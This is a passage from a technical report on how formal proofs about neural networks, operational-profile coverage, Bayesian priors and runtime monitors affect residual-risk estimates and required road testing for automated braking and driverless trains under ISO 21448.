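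Most of the control system can therefore be certified under the existing railway standards. Only obstacle detection needs newer ones, and the report names ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The proof covers the conventional part of the system, while the assumption concerns only obstacle detection. That assumption is as hard to justify as it is for a car, but it is confined to one component with one task.

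To make that component reliable enough, the design uses three detection units, each with two channels. The train accepts a result only if all three units agree, and otherwise it takes the safe option. Peleska and colleagues calculate that hazardous failures would occur less than once per ten million hours, even with cameras alone. The calculation applies to speeds up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. Peleska and colleagues consider driverless high-speed passenger trains impossible to certify for now.

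The low rate depends on the channels failing independently. As a simplified example, suppose three units each overlook an obstacle once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, all three overlook it once in a billion cases. If 1 per cent of each unit's failures have a cause that affects all of them, such as low sun or an animal missing from every training set, they fail together about once in 100,000 cases, 10,000 times as often. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding sensors based on other technologies, such as radar, lidar or infrared. Low sun does not blind a radar, so the remaining dangerous cases would be obstacles that several technologies overlook at once.

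## What does a proof change in the estimate of residual risk?

The rate calculated for the driverless freight train, less than one hazardous failure in ten million hours, can be judged acceptable or not only after somebody has decided how low it has to be. ISO 21448 calls the result of this decision the *acceptance criterion* and defines it as a criterion that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It can be a number, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or a principle, such as making the risk as low as reasonably practicable. A *validation target* is a value that developers use to argue that they meet the criterion, for instance no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length.

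A proof about a neural network can shorten that run, but only if it covers a large share of what the car meets on the road and if the developers can choose which encounters to test.

### From accident statistics to a validation target

Betschinske and colleagues explain how Annex C of ISO 21448 derives a target for an emergency braking system from human driving. Dividing the distance that all vehicles cover in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions. The system must brake without cause no more often than people cause these collisions. The developers can make this limit stricter with a safety factor and correct for collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

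Suppose that in the running example the statistics show one rear-end collision per 5 million kilometres, and the developers apply a safety factor of 2. The limit is then one per 10 million kilometres. Treating every unintended braking as a collision is stricter than necessary, so Annex C also offers a decomposition:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe enough).

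If a car is close behind in one out of ten hazardous brakings, half of those drivers cannot avoid a collision, and every collision counts as harm, then one hazardous braking in 20 leads to harm. The developers can then accept one hazardous braking per 500,000 kilometres, which corresponds to one harmful collision per 10 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues cite a warning from Putze's group that these probabilities can depend on the system, because an automated car influences the situations it gets into.

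### Three million encounters without a failure

Developers can test known scenarios one at a time and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs. They cannot do this for unknown scenarios, but a car driven on ordinary routes meets those as often as they occur in traffic. Developers estimate the risk from unknown scenarios statistically because they can notice hazardous braking without knowing in advance what would cause it.

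Let q be the probability of hazardous braking in one encounter with a road sign. The probability that n independent encounters all pass without it is (1 − q)^n. If q is at the limit T, this probability falls to 5 per cent when

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − T) ≈ 3/T.

So after n encounters without a failure, q is at most about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. ISO 21448 gives the same rule as a distance to be driven without a failure, equal to −ln α divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the accepted chance that a car with exactly that rate passes by luck.

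If the car passes two signs per kilometre, one hazardous braking per 500,000 kilometres equals one per million encounters. The developers need about 3.0 million encounters without hazardous braking, which takes 1.5 million kilometres of driving.

The test is hard to pass even for a safe car. A car that is twice as safe as the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. After a failure, the developers cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because this would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass. They could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but the test would then need 4.7 million encounters.

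ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67 per cent, at which 1.1 million encounters would be enough. They write that raising the confidence level from 67 to 99 per cent multiplies the distance by 4.6, although their formula gives about 4.2.

Stricter limits soon make testing impractical. For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating compliance would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with a single aircraft. Developers with such targets need evidence besides testing, and a proof is an obvious candidate.

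### Separating the trigger from the response

Annex C contains another decomposition, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues originally proposed:

expected hazardous behaviour = P(hazardous behaviour given trigger) × expected triggers.

ISO's example concerns collisions caused by the car detecting an object too late or not at all. These can only happen if there is an object, so the developers can count objects in ordinary traffic data and measure the car's response to them separately, perhaps on a test track. If they estimate each factor with 97.5 per cent confidence, the product of the two estimates holds with at least 95 per cent confidence, because the probability that either estimate is wrong is at most 5 per cent.

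In the running example, the factors are the number of signs per kilometre and the probability of hazardous braking per sign. Raising the confidence for the second factor to 97.5 per cent increases the required number of sign encounters from 3.0 to 3.7 million, but these encounters no longer have to come from one continuous road test, as long as they represent the signs the car will meet.

The decomposition saves more when it contains a frequent intermediate event. Betschinske and colleagues describe a braking system that sometimes wrongly predicts a collision, and then decides whether to brake. If it makes a false prediction every 5,000 kilometres and brakes in 1 per cent of those cases, the developers will have a good estimate of the false prediction rate long before they see many false brakings. They still need data to estimate how often a false prediction leads to braking. One proposal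 is to run the current software on recordings from older vehicles, but the developers then have to show that the false predictions follow the same distribution on both sets of recordings.

A proof about the network can affect only the first factor in ISO's formula, because a verifier cannot prove how many signs there are along the road.

### What coverage is worth

Let p be the coverage, counted here as the share of encounters that lie entirely in the verified domain D. Assume for the moment that no hazard can occur inside D. If r is the probability of hazardous braking in an encounter outside it, then

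q = p · 0 + (1 − p) · r = (1 − p) · r.

To keep q at or below T, the developers need r to be at most T/(1 − p). If the coverage p is 0.6 and the limit T is one in a million, the car can brake hazardously in at most 2.5 of every million encounters outside D. Showing this takes 3(1 − p)/T failure-free encounters outside D, which is 1.2 million in this example.

On the road, however, only a share 1 − p of encounters falls outside D. To collect 3(1 − p)/T of these, the car needs 3/T encounters in total, which is 3.0 million again. The outcome of the 1.8 million encounters inside D was already certain under the assumption, so observing them gave the developers no new information.

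The developers save tests only if they can draw encounters from the profile outside D:

| Coverage p | Unselected road testing | Tests drawn from outside D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 0.0012 | 3.0 million | 2.996 million |
| 0.6 | 3.0 million | 1.2 million |
| 0.99 | 3.0 million | 30,000 |

The second row uses the 0.12 per cent coverage from the running example. That figure refers to single images, and the share of whole encounters would be lower, so the row overstates the benefit of the 820 proofs. Even so, they save only 3,600 of 3.0 million tests.

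At a coverage of 0.6, the developers save a large amount of the work that follows recording, such as labelling the images, replaying them through new software or rebuilding the situation on a test track. They do not save any driving, because a test car has to pass the covered signs to reach the others. A fleet still has to record about 3.0 million encounters to supply 1.2 million outside D.

ISO 21448 provides a precedent for leaving out part of the profile, since it allows developers to omit conditions in which the system is inactive. Betschinske and colleagues consider this sound if the inactivity is guaranteed. However, it is much easier to show that a system is inactive than to show that an active one cannot brake hazardously.

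### What the saving depends on

The developers must be able to tell whether an encounter lies in D. For the pixel balls, they can compare each image with the recorded centres. For a domain defined by haze density, they would have to measure the haze at every sign, and a wrong measurement could remove an uncovered encounter from the test.

They also need to know p. Suppose they estimate it at 0.6 from 10,000 independent encounters. If they split the permitted 5 per cent error equally between the estimate of p and the test outside D, they have to assume a coverage of only 0.59 and test at 97.5 per cent confidence. The number of tests then rises from 1.2 million to 1.5 million. Allowing 0.5 per cent for p and 4.5 per cent for the test reduces it to 1.3 million.

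A change in p after the test matters more. If coverage drops from 0.6 to 0.4 in winter, the same 1.2 million clean encounters only bound q at 1.5 in a million, even if the car performs no worse outside D than before.

The tests outside D must also be representative. Developers who take mostly clear images of uncovered signs will underestimate r. Importance sampling lets them test difficult cases more often and correct for this by weighting each result, but Betschinske and colleagues found no work that combined it with road testing. Artificial scenarios do not solve the problem, since Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and concluded that the results of existing techniques do not meet the requirements of ISO 21448.

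Finally, hazards inside D have to be very rare. A robust label can be wrong, or another part of the car may fail, so let h be the actual probability of hazardous braking in an encounter inside D. Then

q = p · h + (1 − p) · r.

If h is one in a million, the same as the limit, r must not exceed one in a million, and the developers need 3.0 million tests outside D, so the proof saves no tests whatever the coverage. If h is one in ten million, they need about 1.3 million at a coverage of 0.6. To need fewer tests, they therefore have to argue that hazards inside D are much rarer than the limit they are trying to demonstrate, and a proof that a label stays the same does not establish that.

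### Adding up small cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a finer division than "inside" and "outside". They split the input space into small cells. If cell i has the probability Opᵢ under the operational profile, and the network mislabels a fraction λᵢ of the inputs in it, the probability of a wrong label on the next input is

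λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Each cell is smaller than the distance between classes, so all inputs in it should have the same correct label. The method estimates Opᵢ by kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded data point with a small peak of probability density and adds up the peaks. It estimates λᵢ by testing random inputs from the cell.

Their simplest case comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which points on a square can stand for red and green traffic lights. With 62,500 cells, the model's weighted estimate is that 0.49 per cent of inputs get the wrong label. The unweighted average over all cells is lower, at 0.30 per cent, because data points are densest near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

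Dong and colleagues also report an upper bound of 0.4899 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence. This bound is suspiciously close to the estimate. The bound fits their formula only if the number they list as the variance is the standard deviation. If that number is the variance, the bound should be about 0.88 per cent.

For images there are far too many cells to examine. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, which presents an earlier version of the method, first compresses each image to 8 or 16 numbers and then examines only the most probable cells:

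| Dataset | Cells examined | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 170,000 | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.44% |

These estimates have no confidence bounds. They are about 37,000 and 234,000 times one in a million, though λ includes every wrong label and most wrong labels would not make a car brake.

In this model, λᵢ is zero if the network is proved to give the correct label throughout a cell. Proved regions are usually smaller than the cells, and both papers suggest setting λᵢ to the proved share of the cell in that case. This must be a mistake, because λᵢ is the share of errors, and the cautious value is therefore one minus the proved share. With this correction, partial proofs barely lower λᵢ for image networks. In the running example, a proved ball with half the radius of its cell fills only 1/2^4,096 of the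 cell, so λᵢ stays at practically 1.

The same caution applies to unexamined cells. If the developers set λᵢ to zero in fully proved cells and to 1 everywhere else, the formula reduces to λ ≤ 1 − p. A coverage of 0.6 then bounds the probability of a wrong label at 40 per cent. *Assessing the Reliability* suggests examining the cells that make up, for example, 99 per cent of the profile and assuming the worst for the rest, but the remaining 1 per cent alone contributes 0.01 to the bound, which is 10,000 times the limit of one in a million. Proofs alone would have to cover 99.9999 per cent of the profile to meet that limit.

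Cells with no recorded data cause a different problem, because the method takes the network's own majority label as correct. If the network mislabels nearly everything in such a cell, the model treats the cell as almost free of errors. The paper calls this a strong assumption where the network performs very badly, and suggests paying people to label such regions once there is a way to find them.

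### Starting from a belief in zero failures

Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes before the test. A proof could justify a prior belief that the failure probability is exactly zero. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ (theta) that q is zero. The worst case is that all of the remaining belief, 1 − θ, sits just above the limit T, where failures are hardest to detect. After n encounters without a failure, the probability that q exceeds the limit is at most

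(1 − θ)(1 − T)^n / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − T)^n].

For a limit of one in a million, the number of encounters that brings this doubt down to 5 per cent depends heavily on θ:

| Prior belief in zero failures | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.94 million |
| 0.9 | 0.75 million |
| 0.95 | none |

An assessor who is 95 per cent sure at the start needs no test. The method is conservative about everything except θ, so the developers must justify θ at least as carefully as they would plan a test.

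A proof covering 60 per cent of encounters cannot justify much belief that the car never fails, because it does not apply to the other 40 per cent. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) go further and doubt that a perfect neural network exists for any real-world application, because people find failures too easily. On that view, θ for the network as a whole should be close to zero.

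The method is better suited to the inside of the verified domain. Let θ be the assessor's degree of belief that all the proof's assumptions hold and h is therefore zero. If θ is 0.9, the 1.8 million covered encounters in an unselected road test reduce the worst-case probability that h exceeds one in a million from 10 to 1.8 per cent. The covered encounters are therefore still useful because they test the assumptions, and developers who skip them to save effort lose this check.

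The choice of prior can change the result even when the prior includes no special knowledge. Betschinske and colleagues point out that ISO's distance formula follows from a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and would reduce the requirement from 3.0 million to about 1.9 million encounters without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a prior. Dong and colleagues hope their cell model can provide the knowledge for such priors, but its estimates would first need sound confidence bounds.

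### Guarantees for a monitored network

Bensalem and colleagues do not expect a network to be perfect on its own, so they pair it with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups recorded inputs by similarity and draws a box around each group, usually using features the network has learned. It accepts the network's decision if the new input falls in a box with a good record and rejects it if the box has a bad record.

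They propose guarantees on two levels. The first concerns a single box b:

P(error in b ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. The developers calculate them from the recorded inputs in the box. The second has the same form and concerns how often the monitor is wrong about whether a future input falls in one of the confirmed boxes at all. Together they should give a bound on the error over the whole operational profile, but Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula for combining them to future work.

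In outline, the combined failure probability would be the share of accepted inputs times the error rate in the boxes, plus the share of rejected inputs times the failure rate of the fallback. This resembles the coverage formula, with a statistical bound in place of the zero. However, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the suggested tools, would require about 1.5 trillion recorded inputs in a box to bound its error rate at one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. The zero-failure rule still needs 3.0 million per box, so the boxes alone do not reduce the amount of testing.

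Bensalem and colleagues see the same division of labour for the whole car. If perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere, the system analysis needs only one error rate for the network, but if they tend to occur together, it needs a bound for each individual input.

### Scenarios missing from the profile

The strongest objection to weighting by the operational profile is that the profile may omit the scenarios developers are supposed to find under ISO 21448. He and colleagues define residual risk as the average of f(x) over the distribution of scenarios x, where f is 1 for an unsafe scenario and 0 for a safe one. A scenario missing from the distribution, such as the child running at 4 m/s, adds nothing to this average.

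Suppose that road workers sometimes wrap a sign in plastic, that the car meets a wrapped sign once in 200,000 encounters, and that it always brakes hard when it does. This alone makes hazardous braking five times as frequent as the limit allows. If the developers estimate the profile from 10,000 recorded encounters, there is a 95 per cent chance that none includes a wrapped sign. Kernel density estimation then gives such images almost no weight, so they hardly affect the cell model.

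A road test of 3.0 million encounters would include about 15 wrapped signs, and the car would fail. The car would also fail a test of 1.2 million encounters outside D if the developers took them from real driving. If the developers instead generated the encounters from a profile based on the 10,000 recordings, the car would probably pass. Plain random testing works better for unknown scenarios because it doesn't require a written profile.

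Developers can at least calculate the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency has not yet appeared in their data, using a method by Hauer and colleagues that Betschinske and colleagues describe. The method does not measure how dangerous the missing type is.

The profile also changes with the car. In He and colleagues' formula, the distribution depends on the system's behaviour as well as its surroundings. In the running example, most of the covered images are probably dark, with little contrast. If the developers restrict the function at night, these images disappear from the profile and the coverage falls, although every proof remains valid.

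### Wording a claim for the safety file

Newer documents leave room for a proof as evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, does so by considering an AI system that meets its safety requirements only in part of the input space. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, the document on automated driving published in 2025, suggested that cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person need about as much road testing as current systems that a driver must supervise. They also note that the usual calculation would give an unachievable test distance at higher levels of automation. Other evidence would have to make up the difference, but neither passage specifies how many test kilometres a proof can replace.

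An assessor could accept this claim for the running example, if the records support it:

> The verifier proved that network version 7 assigns the label "no vehicle" to every image within 2/255 of any of 820 recorded sign images. About 0.12 per cent of sign images from the fleet are within that distance. The estimate of residual risk does not use these proofs. It is based on 3.0 million independent encounters with road signs, sampled over a full year in the intended area of use, in which the complete car never braked hazardously. With 95 per cent confidence, the probability of hazardous braking at a sign is below one in a million encounters under these conditions.

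The following claim uses the same proofs but overreaches:

> Formal verification succeeded for 82 per cent of the sign images and covers infinitely many unrecorded images. It therefore eliminates 82 per cent of the unknown hazardous scenarios and reduces the required road testing from 3.0 million to 540,000 encounters.

The first sentence is true. The second wrongly equates the verifier's success rate with coverage. It is also valid only if hazards are spread evenly over the profile, and they may all lie outside the verified domain. Even real coverage of 82 per cent would not shorten an unselected road test.

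Developers whose proofs do cover 60 per cent of encounters could take some credit, but they would have to show an assessor how they checked whether each encounter was in the domain, when and where they measured the coverage, and how they sampled encounters outside it. They would also need to argue that hazardous braking inside the domain happens much less often than the limit, say once in ten million encounters. After allowing for that risk and for uncertainty in the coverage, they would need about 1.4 million tests outside the domain, still less than half of 3.0 million.
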